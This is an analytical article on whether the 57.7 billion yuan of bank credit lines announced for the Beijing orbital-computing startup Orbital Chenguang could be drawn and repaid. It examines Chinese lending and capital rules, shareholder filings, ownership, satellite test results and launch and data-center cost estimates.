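If two or more banks finance the same project, the rules in principle require them to form a syndicate and lend in agreed shares under one contract, through an agent bank. This is meant to stop a company from financing the same project twice or borrowing too much. For one constellation, a single syndicated loan from the banks that still wanted to take part would probably have to replace the twelve separate offers.

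The current rules on syndicated loans took effect in November 2024. *China Revises Syndicated Loan Rules for First Time in 13 Years* (Du, 2024) reports that they were the first revision since 2011 and lowered the thresholds for lead banks to encourage cooperation on large loans. *New Measures on Syndicated Loans* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists the new limits. A sole lead bank should take at least 15 percent of the loan and leave at least 30 percent to others. If several banks arrange the loan together, each should take at least 10 percent, and no bank should take more than 70 percent.

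Twelve equal credit lines would not meet these required shares. In a single loan of 57.7 billion yuan, each bank would have 8.3 percent, too little to be an arranger. A bank leading alone would need to provide at least 8.7 billion yuan, nearly twice the average line. At least one bank would therefore have to take on much more risk than it would with an equal share, unless the regulator accepted an exception.

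The syndicate could divide the loan into up to three parts with different terms, such as a short one for satellites and a longer one for ground stations. *China's New Syndicated Loan Measures*, a guide by the law firm KWM, points out that the rules do not deal with club loans, which a borrower arranges with a few banks it already knows. It could therefore be unclear how the rules apply to an informal group drawn from the twelve banks.

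China also has trial rules on joint credit, issued in 2018 to stop companies from borrowing more from several banks than they can repay. The rules apply when a company owes at least 5 billion yuan in total to three or more banks. The banks must then share information and agree on a joint ceiling for the company's borrowing, with a warning when it has used 90 percent of that ceiling. If the company owes between 2 billion and 5 billion yuan, the arrangement is optional for the banks.

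These thresholds apply to money owed, so offers of credit alone do not trigger the rules. Orbital Chenguang would reach the 5 billion yuan threshold after borrowing less than 9 percent of the announced 57.7 billion. The banks would then have to work out how much debt the company could bear, and their joint ceiling could be far below the announced total.

The limit on lending to a single borrower is much less of an obstacle. China's Commercial Bank Law caps such lending at 10 percent of the bank's capital. Bank of Hangzhou, the smallest of the twelve, has more than 150 billion yuan of capital, so it could lend over 15 billion, about three times the average line. Agricultural Bank of China has roughly 4 trillion yuan and could lend the entire 57.7 billion without reaching the cap.

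A second set of limits, from 2018, also covers other kinds of risk, such as guarantees. It caps a bank's total exposure to one nonbank client at 15 percent of its tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, and its exposure to a group of connected clients at 20 percent. For Bank of Hangzhou, the first cap would be around 20 billion yuan. The group limit could restrict lending if the institute and Orbital Chenguang both borrowed, but only for sums far above the average credit line.

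### Why an unused credit line costs a bank little

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. The more risk a bank takes, the more capital it needs, and its shareholders expect a return on that capital. The main test of whether a bank has enough is the ratio of its capital to its risk-weighted assets. *商业银行资本管理办法* (2023) defines this ratio. An ordinary loan to a company without a strong credit rating generally counts in full toward risk-weighted assets, while safer assets count for less.

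To calculate how much capital a bank needs, the rules treat 40 percent of an undrawn credit line as a loan if the commitment binds the bank, and 10 percent if the bank can cancel it at any time without conditions. The share can fall to zero if the bank charges no fee for the line, requires a new application for each drawdown, and keeps full power to refuse after checking the borrower's credit. A strategic agreement that leaves every loan to later approval could meet these conditions. A bank also needs no capital for a letter of intent that doesn't promise a loan.

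The table's illustration for this deal assumes that the bank needs capital equal to 10.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which is the 8 percent minimum plus a standard buffer. The largest banks need somewhat more.

| What the bank has given | Share counted as a loan | Capital for an average line (4.8 billion yuan) | Capital for all 57.7 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent, or a line that meets the zero conditions | 0% | None | None |
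| Other line the bank can cancel at any time | 10% | About 50 million yuan | About 0.6 billion yuan |
| Committed line | 40% | About 200 million yuan | About 2.4 billion yuan |
| Loan paid out | 100% | About 500 million yuan | About 6.1 billion yuan |

If shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year on their capital, an average committed line costs the bank about 20 million yuan a year before it lends anything. Banks charge commitment fees partly to cover this cost. The amount in a letter of intent is a poor measure of how much risk the bank has accepted, because the letter ties up no capital.

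### An empty ceremony or a useful signal

Such credit lines can be read as mostly ceremonial. The bank gets publicity from its association with a fashionable company, and the company gets a large figure to announce, but neither has to do anything further. The rules are consistent with this reading because almost all the serious checks can come after the announcement.

A provincial plan also suggests that credit in China can sit unused after a bank has granted it. In November 2024, the government of Heilongjiang, a northeastern province, published *黑龙江省金融服务实体经济若干措施* (2024), a plan to increase lending. It calls for banks to look again at projects to which they have already granted credit and to speed up drawdowns.

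The same plan also supports the more favorable reading. It encourages banks to join the planning of industrial projects early, help work out where the income will come from, and bring in as much bank lending as possible. A bank that has done this for Orbital Chenguang would already know the company's managers, contracts and costs, so it could approve a loan application faster than a bank starting from nothing.

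An early agreement can save even more time if the bank has already given the company an internal credit rating and approved a ceiling on its total credit. Chinese banks must manage all their credit to a client and its corporate group together, so a later loan would have to fit under such a ceiling anyway. The loan review committee could then concentrate on the satellites and their customers.

Political support might also help an application, but banks still want to be repaid. The Tsinghua University Press textbook gives the example of China Construction Bank, which in 2008 added 211 billion yuan of loans for small and medium-sized companies, farming and disaster relief, which the state wanted it to support. More than 90 percent of its new corporate lending that year still went to clients rated A or higher.

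Orbital Chenguang's letters of intent fit the first reading better, and its signed agreements fit the second only if the banks did some of this work before signing. The best evidence that they did would be a formal credit approval (授信批复), in which a bank records its internal decision and any conditions. Orbital Chenguang has not published one from any of the twelve banks.

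## What company registers and shareholder filings show about the money

No formal credit approval is available to examine, so the next best evidence is the money Orbital Chenguang has received. Most of the public information about that money comes from Shunho, the packaging maker that owns more than a fifth of the company. Shunho is listed in Shenzhen (002565), so it must publish audited accounts, report related-party deals, and disclose anything likely to significantly affect its share price.

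Zhang Shancong, who chairs Orbital Chenguang, was also a director of Shunho in January 2026, when Shunho's board approved buying about 75 million yuan of new shares in Orbital Chenguang. He abstained and the other five directors voted in favor, according to the board's resolution.

Shunho also benefits when investors are excited about computing in space. In late November 2026 its shares traded at 167 times its yearly earnings, compared with an average of 21 for the paper industry. They had just outperformed the market by more than 20 percent over three trading days, which counts as abnormal trading under the exchange's rules.

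In a notice dated December 1, 2026, Shunho warned investors that Orbital Chenguang was a startup and had not yet made a profit. It said commercial use could come later and earn less than expected, and that parts reliability, heat, power and communications bandwidth were still problems. Shunho described itself as only an investor and said its own business had no synergy with the startup's. Companies word such notices cautiously, but Shunho had no reason to invent the statement about profit.

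An investor had suggested in September that commercial use was five to ten years away. According to Shunho's record of the meeting, the company replied that it had paid for its shares with its own funds and was keeping track of the investment. It did not say whether it agreed with the estimate.

### What Shunho's accounts reveal

Shunho bought its first shares in Orbital Chenguang in 2025 for 110 million yuan. In its audited accounts for the end of that year, Shunho valued the stake at 109.04 million yuan, after deducting 0.96 million for its share of the startup's losses. Shunho owned about 19.3 percent at the time, so Orbital Chenguang lost roughly 5 million yuan between the purchase and December 31.

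That is very little for a company building a satellite. Orbital Chenguang may have counted some of its spending as an asset, or the institute may have paid for part of the work. The figure also leaves out any losses before Shunho invested.

Shunho's accounts do not give Orbital Chenguang's assets, debts or revenue. Shunho publishes those details only for two affiliated companies that it classes as important, a carton printer in Yuxi and a manufacturer in Shenzhen. It classed Orbital Chenguang as unimportant, although its stake in the company had a higher book value than its stake in either of the other two.

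Shunho's announcement 2026-004, published on January 14, 2026, is more likely to contain such figures, because Chinese companies normally include the target's main financial results when they announce this kind of purchase. However, any balance sheet from January would predate the bank credit lines by three months.

A loan to Orbital Chenguang would also not show in the value Shunho reports for its stake, because Shunho records its share of the startup's net assets (assets minus debts). If the startup borrowed 1 billion yuan, its cash and debts would both rise by 1 billion, and the value of the stake would not change.

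Interest is easier to detect. At 3 percent, the same loan would cost 30 million yuan a year, and Shunho's share of that would be almost seven times the loss it recorded for 2025. The interest could still go unseen at first, because Chinese accounting rules let a company add it to the cost of an asset that takes a long time to build.

### How much the share sales raised

Orbital Chenguang announced share sales in April, May and June 2026 without saying how much it raised. Shunho's filings give the amounts for April and for an additional sale in January, and allow estimates for May and June.

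In January, a partnership called 椿辰星迹 (Chuncheng Xingji) paid 20 million yuan for 239,130 yuan of new registered capital, or 83.6 yuan for each yuan of capital, according to a translated filing by Shanghai Shunhao New Materials Technology (Shunho), *Progress Announcement on Capital Increase and Related Transactions* (2026). Shunho paid the same price in January and for its first shares in 2025.

The April buyers paid 170 million yuan for 1.35 million yuan of Orbital Chenguang's registered capital, or 125.8 yuan per yuan of capital, according to Shunho's filing of April 4. That price was 50 percent higher than in January, although Orbital Chenguang had not yet launched a satellite. The deal valued the company at 1 billion yuan before the new money and 1.17 billion after it.

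In April, Shunho gave up its right to buy, and its stake fell from 27.8 to 23.8 percent. Another partnership related to Shunho, 椿辰光迹 (Chuncheng Guangji), invested 25 million of the 170 million yuan.

The only figures for May and June are for registered capital, which was 9.30 million yuan after the April sale. 金融界 reported at the end of June that the registered capital had just risen from about 9.54 million to 10.02 million yuan. The May investors therefore probably received about 0.24 million yuan of registered capital, and the June investors about 0.48 million.

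At the April price, these amounts would have cost almost exactly 30 million and 60 million yuan. Such round totals suggest that the price stayed the same, but a doubled price would also have given round totals of 60 million and 120 million.

| Sale | New registered capital | Amount paid | Price per yuan of registered capital | Implied value of the company afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunho's first purchase, 2025 | 1.32 million yuan | 110 million yuan | 83.6 yuan | 570 million yuan |
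| January 2026 | 1.14 million | 95 million | 83.6 | 665 million |
| April 2026 | 1.35 million | 170 million | 125.8 | 1.17 billion |
| May 2026 (estimate) | 0.24 million | 30 million | 125.8 | 1.20 billion |
| June 2026 (estimate) | 0.48 million | 60 million | 125.8 | 1.26 billion |

The five sales total about 465 million yuan, of which Shunho's filings document 375 million. This figure leaves out what a Lenovo fund and Chuncheng Xingji paid for their first shares. It also leaves out the 140 million yuan or more that the institute received from Lenovo and the city, because some of that money may have gone into the same shares.

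### Why registered capital is the wrong comparison

The June investors received about 4.8 percent of the company for 0.48 million yuan of registered capital. If that were the price they paid, the whole company would be worth 10 million yuan, and the bank credit lines would be almost 5,800 times that amount.

Registered capital mainly determines how ownership is divided. Of the 170 million yuan that investors paid in April, only 1.35 million went into registered capital. The other 168.65 million went into a capital reserve, which also belongs to the company and can pay for satellites.

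The 465 million yuan raised from investors is a better comparison for the credit lines. The 57.7 billion yuan of credit lines is about 124 times that amount, though this ratio still compares money the company has received with money that banks might lend.

The money raised also limits how much the company could borrow. Project capital must cover at least 20 percent of a project's cost, so 465 million yuan could support loans of up to 1.86 billion yuan, about 3 percent of the announced total. The actual limit is lower because the company has already spent some of the money.

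To borrow the full amount, Orbital Chenguang would need 14.4 billion yuan of project capital. If it raised that by selling shares at the April price, its present shareholders together would keep only 8 percent of the company. They would presumably wait for a much higher price, and to get it the company would have to show that its satellites work and have customers.

The April agreement also restricts how Orbital Chenguang may use the money. The company may spend it on research, production, equipment and expanding its business, but may not repay debts with it unless every shareholder agrees, so a bank cannot count on this cash for repayment. The company also needs the April investors' consent to use the money for outside investments, which might include funding a separate project company of the kind banks prefer for large loans.

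### Who bought the shares

The table groups the investors named in 上海证券报 by who backs them. The grouping is approximate because many Chinese funds mix public and private money.

| Sale | State-backed | Linked to a bank | Linked to an industrial or technology company | Private, mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 中信建投投资 (China Securities) | None named | Anhui Xinhua Group, Kunlun Capital | Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital, Inno Angel Fund, Zhike Industrial Investment, Lizhe Fund |
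| May | Beijing's AI industry fund, Beijing's commercial space and low-altitude economy fund, a fund of Capital Science and Technology Development Group, a Zhongguancun Science City fund | None named | None named | None named |
| June | 国科投资 (CAS Investment) | 工融顺禧 (ICBC), 建信北京 (China Construction Bank) | Baidu Ventures, Huaqiang Capital | Addor Capital, Feitu Ventures |

The April buyers were mostly private funds. China in Space translated one buyer's name, 中信建投投资, as CITIC Securities Investment, but the firm belongs to China Securities, a different broker whose main shareholders are the city of Beijing and the central government. There were ten buyers, including Chuncheng Guangji, according to Shunho's filing. Press reports name only eight others, so one buyer is unidentified, unless one of the eight invested through two entities.

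All four May investors are funds backed by the city, its districts or its companies. If the estimate that they paid 30 million yuan in total is right, they bought about 2.5 percent of the company. Their investment is firmer support than officials' promises, but it is less than a fifth of what the April investors paid.

The June buyers included funds tied to Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) and China Construction Bank, two of the country's largest banks. Neither bank is among the twelve that offered credit. Chinese rules let some bank subsidiaries and funds hold company shares, and shares suit a risky startup better than loans do.

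None of the named investors has an obvious tie to any of the twelve lenders. An affiliate of Industrial Bank bought shares in Lanyue, the satellite parts maker. If an affiliate of one of the twelve had bought shares in Orbital Chenguang, that would suggest the bank had studied the company closely. But a bank can be serious about lending without buying shares, and affiliates of the twelve may buy some later.

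### Who controls the company

上海证券报 names the institute as Orbital Chenguang's actual controller. Under Chinese company law, an actual controller is whoever can direct a company through shares, contracts or other arrangements, so the institute does not need to own most of the shares.

The table shows who owned the company after the April sale. The June column is based on the assumption that the earlier shareholders did not buy or sell shares in May and June.

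| Shareholder | After April | After June |
|---|---|---|
| 星空创新 (Xingkong Chuangxin), a company | 25.8% | 24.0% |
| Shunho | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 星轨创合 (Xinggui Chuanghe), a partnership | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| 星研创合 (Xingyan Chuanghe), a partnership | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Two partnerships related to Shunho | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Lenovo's fund for small and medium-sized companies | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other April investors | 12.4% | 11.5% |
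| May investors | – | 2.4% |
| June investors | – | 4.8% |

The institute is not on the list because it holds its shares indirectly, probably through one or more of the three entities whose names begin with 星 (star). In the April agreement, these three entities, the company and its two founders take responsibility for the company's promises to investors. The founders are Zhang Shancong and Zhang Zheyu, who is the company's legal representative. These promises concern the share sale and do not guarantee any bank loan.

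The three entities owned about 73 percent of Orbital Chenguang before the January sale and 54 percent after April. By the end of June their combined stake had probably fallen just below half. They are still by far the largest bloc if they vote together, but they can no longer outvote the other shareholders. Chinese law requires a two-thirds majority for a capital increase, so they will need support from other shareholders for every new share sale.

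Shunho and its two related partnerships together hold about 28 percent of the startup. Shunho does not treat it as a subsidiary, and its accounts describe its position as significant influence, which is less than control.

In an unusual clause of the April agreement, the company and its founders also promise that the institute's "nature" (性质) and indirect shareholding will not obstruct future capital-market dealings such as a stock market listing. If either does, the company and founders must get the institute to fix the problem or sell its shares. Control of Orbital Chenguang could therefore change before a listing, which a bank would have to consider before making a ten-year loan.

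The clause suggests that the investors saw the institute's legal status as a possible problem, but Shunho's filing does not specify that status. Chinese research institutes of this kind are often either public institutions set up by government bodies or nonprofits founded with nongovernment money. In a listing, regulators might ask whether a public institution had permission to own the shares, or how a nonprofit could profit from selling them.

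Whether Orbital Chenguang can accurately be called a private firm also depends on the institute's legal status. The company's shares do not trade on an exchange, and no government body is known to own a majority. But if the institute is a public institution, the state controls the company through it. If the institute is a nongovernment nonprofit, "private" is closer to the truth, though the city has funded the institute and city-backed funds own shares in the company. Calling it "a startup controlled by a Beijing research institute" avoids the problem.

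Banks often assume that a government will rescue a company it owns, so they lend to such companies at lower interest rates. They have less reason to assume this about Orbital Chenguang, because the city could let it fail without defaulting on the city's own debts.

### Looking for a drawdown

None of the Shunho filings described here mentions Orbital Chenguang borrowing from a bank. Shunho's board approved the 2025 accounts four days after the credit lines became public, but the accounts do not mention them. That omission means little, because an unused credit line for another company does not change Shunho's finances.

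The notice of December 1 is better evidence. In it, Shunho's board said it knew of no undisclosed information that could greatly affect the company's share price. News that Orbital Chenguang had borrowed several billion yuan would probably have had such an effect, since investors were already buying Shunho for its link to computing in space. The board would probably also have known about the borrowing, particularly if Zhang was still a director.

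Shunho could reasonably have considered a loan of 20 million yuan too small to report, so the notice makes a large drawdown unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

According to the filings, Shunho had guaranteed debts only within its own group at the end of 2025. Banks might have looked to it for support because it is the largest listed company among Orbital Chenguang's known shareholders, apart from the groups behind some of the funds. A guarantee for Orbital Chenguang would need shareholders' approval and a public announcement, and the December notice mentions no guarantee.

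Shunho's accounts show what evidence of a drawdown looks like. For each of its own credit lines, they list the bank branch, ceiling, length and amount in use. At the end of 2025, Shunho and its subsidiaries had lines totaling 863.5 million yuan from seven banks and were using 268 million, or 31 percent. Loans made up 171.5 million of that, and the rest was mostly bank acceptances and letters of credit.

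Four of the seven banks are also among Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks. Shunho had borrowed 90 million yuan of a 150 million yuan line from CITIC Bank and none of a 50 million yuan line from Huaxia Bank. It had sales of almost 1.2 billion yuan that year and could presumably have borrowed more. Companies often keep credit in reserve, so an unused line does not mean that a bank has refused to lend.

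China Merchants Bank, one of these banks, required a mortgage on buildings and land with a book value of about 63 million yuan when it gave a Shunho printing subsidiary in Qujing a credit line of 50 million yuan. The subsidiary made a profit of almost 30 million yuan in 2025 and had not used the line by the end of the year. Orbital Chenguang has no profit, and its average credit line is almost a hundred times as large as the subsidiary's.

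If one of the twelve banks lent against Orbital Chenguang's equipment or customer payments, it would normally register its claim with the central bank's credit reference center, whose registry outsiders can search by company name. A pledge of the company's shares would appear in the company register. An unsecured loan would appear in neither. Banks report such loans to the central bank's credit database, but outsiders can see a company's record there only with the company's consent.

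## What the test satellite and cost figures imply for borrowing and repayment

A bank considering a loan to Orbital Chenguang has one satellite to examine. Chenguang-1 (辰光一号) reached orbit on July 24, 2026. It weighs about 400 kg, and its power peaks at 6 kW, about as much as two or three electric kettles use.

The satellite carries one server with eight processor cards, which together provide 25,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) of four-bit computing power. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua told Beijing Daily that such a server can run common AI models smoothly, although ground data centers link thousands of cards.

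This is a lot for one satellite by Chinese standards. The whole Three-Body constellation, led by Zhejiang Laboratory, has only 5,000 TOPS, according to 光明日报's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？“在轨AI”把算力搬上天* (2026). The two figures may refer to different precisions, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

### What four months in orbit have tested

According to 张, Zhang Shancong presented the results on November 27. The solar array concentrates sunlight onto its cells, and the power system runs at 270 volts, which Zhang says is the highest of any spacecraft in orbit. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the wiring can be lighter.

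Heat leaves through a flexible graphene radiator that, according to Zhang, can shed 500 watts per square meter. At that rate, 12 square meters would be enough for the full 6 kW. The claim is plausible, because the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives about 500 watts per square meter for one side of a good radiator (ε = 0.9) at 41 °C. Wen Yonggang's team at Nanyang Technological University calculated 400 to 500 watts at 40 to 50 °C (刘晓洁, 2026, *让算力在太空跑起来？天基算力从科幻到现实还需闯三关*). At 500 watts per square meter, a 1 GW data center would need two square kilometers of radiator.

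Chenguang-1 has also run six AI models, four specialized and two general. The work included both inference (getting answers from a trained model) and training. Since November 27 the institute has let outside users book the satellite for experiments.

These tests show that the design can power and cool a server in orbit and exchange data with the ground. They give much less evidence of how much computing a customer could count on. The 6 kW figure is a peak, and Zhang gave no average. Chips slow down when they overheat, so a server can run far below its rated speed.

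ADA Space, a rival, has published better evidence on this point. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested its newer satellites. One trained a large model continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, according to 界面新闻's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026). That is about half an orbit, whereas training a leading model on the ground takes weeks. Orbital Chenguang has not published outside tests of this kind.

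Four months is also too short to show how long the hardware lasts. Radiation damages chips over years and can flip bits in a model's memory at any time. Wen's team has designed software to tolerate these errors but has tested it mainly in simulation. And a single satellite cannot show whether many satellites can dock and work as one data center, as the last phase of the plan requires.

### What the launch price implies

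Xu Guoguang, chief designer of the Gravity-1 rocket, said in September 2026 that launching a payload to a 500 km orbit on mainstream Chinese rockets costs about 40,000 yuan per kilogram. At that price, launching one 400 kg satellite costs about 16 million yuan. The table applies the same price to larger numbers of satellites, assuming each is a copy of Chenguang-1.

| Total power | Satellites | Launch cost |
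|---|---|---|
| 200 kW, the target for 2027 | 34 | 544 million yuan |
| 22 MW | 3,600 | 57.7 billion yuan, the whole credit total |
| 1 GW, one data center of the last phase | 167,000 | 2.7 trillion yuan |

Launching the first constellation would cost less than 1 percent of the $8.4 billion in credit that the twelve banks have offered, but launching a single gigawatt center would cost 46 times that total.

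A realistic first loan would therefore be in the hundreds of millions of yuan. The owners would have to put in at least 20 percent of the 544 million, or about 109 million, and Orbital Chenguang may still have that much from its share sales.

The 2027 target also includes 1,000 POPS of computing, which would take 40 copies of Chenguang-1. The planned ratio of computing to power is close to the satellite's ratio for four-bit operations. That suggests the planners were counting four-bit operations, which undermines the comparison with ground data centers.

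These launch costs are rough, and several of the simplifications make them too low. Satellites can't run at peak power all the time. The planned orbit is 700 to 800 km up, and a rocket can carry less there than to 500 km. The table also leaves out the cost of building the satellites. But Chenguang-1 is a prototype, and later designs should produce more power for their weight.

Xu's price may also be too low. *太空算力无需复刻马斯克，中国走通导遥渐进天地协同之路* (谢鹰, 2026) gives a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan per kilogram for Chinese launches to low orbit. At those prices, launching a gigawatt would cost 3.3 to 6.7 trillion yuan.

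Even with the money, the company would have to find enough rockets. The 34 satellites would weigh 13.6 tonnes in total. Kinetica-1, the rocket that launched Chenguang-1, had carried just over 16 tonnes to orbit in all its flights by then, according to 付. An executive at the rocket company Galactic Energy told 胡 that China has too few rockets for the satellites waiting to launch.

### Cheaper rockets and lighter satellites

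Reusable rockets and lighter satellites could improve these numbers a great deal. The rockets would lower the launch price per kilogram, and the satellites would need fewer kilograms for each kilowatt.

谢鹰 puts the launch cost of SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 at $2,700 per kilogram and the target for its larger Starship at $200. Chenguang-1 weighs 67 kg per kilowatt of peak power. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) calculates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt that reaches the servers and uses 40 kg as an example. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) lists SpaceX's V3 Starlink satellite at 2,000 kg and 100 kW, or 20 kg per kilowatt, but the 100 kW is the output of its solar panels, and Starlink is a communications satellite.

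The next table combines these figures, converting dollars at the rate in the April announcement.

| Launch price per kg | Mass per kW | Launch cost of 1 GW | Power that 57.7 billion yuan could launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 yuan (China now) | 67 kg | 2.7 trillion yuan | 22 MW |
| 40,000 yuan | 40 kg | 1.6 trillion yuan | 36 MW |
| 18,500 yuan (Falcon 9) | 67 kg | 1.2 trillion yuan | 47 MW |
| 18,500 yuan | 40 kg | 740 billion yuan | 78 MW |
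| 1,400 yuan (Starship target) | 40 kg | 55 billion yuan | 1 GW |
| 1,400 yuan | 20 kg | 27 billion yuan | 2.1 GW |

The credit lines would cover the launch of a gigawatt center only at the Starship price. Orbital Chenguang could not buy that launch from SpaceX, because American export controls keep Chinese satellites off American rockets. It would have to wait for an equally cheap Chinese rocket.

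China is making progress toward reusable rockets. 胡 reports that the Long March 10B and Zhuque-3 rockets have both recovered their first stages. The savings, however, come from flying a recovered stage many times. 谢鹰 estimated in July 2026 that China was at least five years behind SpaceX in reusable rockets. If that is right, a loan in the next few years would mostly pay for launches at about today's prices.

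谢鹰 also warns that copying SpaceX's approach could waste enormous resources and recommends first adding light computing to existing kinds of satellites. That would need much less credit than the twelve banks have offered.

### How the cost compares with a data center on the ground

A cheap launch would still not be enough if the satellites themselves cost too much. Turyshev expresses the main cost limit roughly as follows:

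(L + B) × m ≤ C

L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the mass in kilograms per kilowatt of server power. C is the cost per kilowatt of a ground data center's infrastructure. The full version adds communications and operating costs to the left side.

Turyshev takes C, the ground cost, as $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At Chenguang-1's 67 kg per kilowatt, the limit falls to $150 to $600. China's launch price is about $5,800 per kilogram, so launch alone costs about ten to forty times that limit. Turyshev's values for C are American, and a lower ground cost in China would make the limit stricter.

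Most other estimates are less extreme because they are based on American rockets and better satellites. Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch estimated in June 2026 that orbital data centers cost more than three times as much as ground ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家* (2026). Wood Mackenzie (2026), an energy research firm, also puts the cost at three times or more, and the consultancy BCG (2026) puts it at 2.5 to 3 times.

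NSDPI, the University of Virginia group, reached a much higher ratio in May. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) includes a third estimate, from a podcast guest.

| Estimate for 1 GW | In orbit | On the ground | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, five years | $51 billion | $16 billion | 3.2 |
| NSDPI, five years, without chips | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion | 8.2 |
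| NSDPI, with major technical advances | $15.4 billion | $16.6 billion | 0.9 |
| Futurum, without computing hardware | $75 billion | $17 billion | 4.4 |

Lynch assumes the satellites last about five years, with almost no chance to repair or upgrade them. About $50 billion of the $51 billion goes to building the system, so a borrower would need nearly all the money before it earned anything.

NSDPI used a public model by Andrew McCalip, with a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram and satellite hardware at $22 per watt. The model leaves out insurance and maintenance, which would raise the cost in orbit. It also assumes the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, but they would get much more sunlight in the dawn-dusk orbit the institute has chosen. If the cost fell in proportion, constant sunlight would bring it down to about $81 billion, still five times the ground figure.

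In the case where orbit is cheaper, launch costs $30 per kilogram, satellite hardware costs fall by more than half, and power per kilogram nearly triples. McCalip thinks only SpaceX is in a position to achieve this. Cheap launch alone is not enough, because even at $1 per kilogram the model still gives a cost of $58.9 billion.

Supporters expect costs to fall quickly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years (Parrack and finm, 2026, *Will we really put data centers in space?*). In China, Xie Hongjun of the rocket company iSpace told 刘怡鹤 that building computing capacity in orbit could become cheaper than on the ground within five years, as reusable rockets enter regular service (刘怡鹤, 2026, *太空算力“星”途*). Both men's companies would profit from such a shift, and iSpace set up an orbital computing subsidiary in March 2026.

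The research firm SemiAnalysis also expects the costs of orbital and ground-based data centers to converge, but only in the late 2030s, according to a summary in *Data Centers In Space?* (2026). Loans made now would normally fall due before then.

Another argument for orbit is that ground data centers are becoming more expensive. Futurum points to guidance from the chipmaker Nvidia that its next systems could cost $100 billion per gigawatt, more than the $75 billion estimate for orbit. But the $75 billion excludes computing hardware, which an orbital center also has to buy. If Nvidia's figure includes chips, as it appears to, the comparison is unfair.

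Free sunlight also offers limited savings. Parrack and finm describe cheap energy as the main case for orbital data centers, but NSDPI puts power at only 7 to 13 percent of a ground center's operating costs. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that a later paper by Turyshev found orbital centers would cost 19 to 29 percent more than ground centers even with launch at $100 per kilogram. The two would cost the same only if ground centers paid about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in Texas.

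These ratios are rough, but they all imply that an orbital center built with today's technology could not compete on price for ordinary AI work. To repay a loan in the next few years, Orbital Chenguang would need customers who have a reason to pay extra.

### What could repay a loan

Orbital Chenguang has not announced a paying customer. 张 names three users of Chenguang-1: China Mobile's research institute, the satellite operations company 中科天塔 (Zhongke Tianta) and Spacety, which built the satellite. Zhongke Tianta is a core member of the institute's consortium, and its model monitors the satellite's health, according to 李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*. Only China Mobile's institute has no obvious part in building or running the satellite.

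A city official gave a larger number at the November meeting, saying that test services were open to more than 100 users. That figure covers two Beijing platforms, according to 北京青年报. The official did not say how many had used the services or whether anyone had paid.

The most promising early business is processing data from other satellites. 光明日报 reports that less than a tenth of useful satellite data reaches the ground. 陈, 宋 and 张 (2026), in *抢占太空算力战略制高点*, expect more than 2,300 observation satellites by 2032, producing 230 petabytes a day. Turyshev also considers such processing a credible early use.

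Faster warnings can be worth paying for. In November 2025, a model on the Three-Body constellation detected a fire in northwest China and mapped its smoke. A weather satellite that joined the constellation in July 2026 can produce warnings within minutes, compared with 90 minutes for the traditional process.

But the weather satellite launched on the same rocket as Chenguang-1 carries its own AI computer, so its owner doesn't need to rent a server on another satellite for that job. Operators with older satellites could be better customers, but many of these lack a link that could send Chenguang-1 large amounts of data. Much of the lost data may also have little value, since operators haven't paid for more ground stations to collect it.

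Governments are the most likely buyers for now. Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences told 刘怡鹤 that most uses of orbital computing, such as disaster prevention and ocean monitoring, depend on public money. Ding thinks large constellations will also need frequent, valuable commercial work, and expects large-scale commercial use to begin around 2030.

If a bank lent 435 million yuan, or 80 percent of the launch cost of 34 satellites, at 3.5 percent interest over five years, the company would owe about 87 million yuan of principal and 15 million of interest in the first year. The first constellation would therefore have to earn roughly 102 million yuan that year to cover the loan payments.

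With eight cards on each satellite, the constellation would have 272 cards. Each would have to bring in about 375,000 yuan ($55,000) that year to cover the loan. For comparison, NSDPI gives a price of $27,000 to $40,000 for an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. The company would also have to pay for staff, ground stations and any debt it took on to build the satellites.

### Why lenders would find this income hard to accept as security

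Chinese law lets a company pledge money that customers will owe it in the future. That pledge is worth little to a bank that doesn't know who will pay, how much and for how long. Ding says China still lacks standards for measuring, pricing and renting out orbital computing. Without an established price, a loan officer would have little basis for judging a sales forecast.

Government contracts would solve part of the problem, because a city or ministry is more likely to pay than a startup. However, China's 2020 rules on government purchases of services normally limit contracts to one year, with a maximum of three, so a five-year loan would depend on officials renewing the contract at least once. A supplier can use such a contract to help it borrow, but the government buyer is not allowed to guarantee the supplier's debt.

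The satellites that serve as collateral also generate the income, so if one fails, its customers stop paying and it becomes worthless as collateral at the same time. By contrast, a lender to a power plant whose customer goes bankrupt still has a claim on a working plant. Insurance can cover a failed launch or an early breakdown, but not normally a lack of customers.

Chips also become outdated quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a replacement interval of four years, within a range of three to five. The satellite company Yinglong has a seven-year loan from Industrial Bank, but a weather satellite with old electronics can still produce measurements that customers will buy. A computing satellite with four-year-old chips would have to compete with much faster chips, so a bank would probably want most of its money back within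 about four years.

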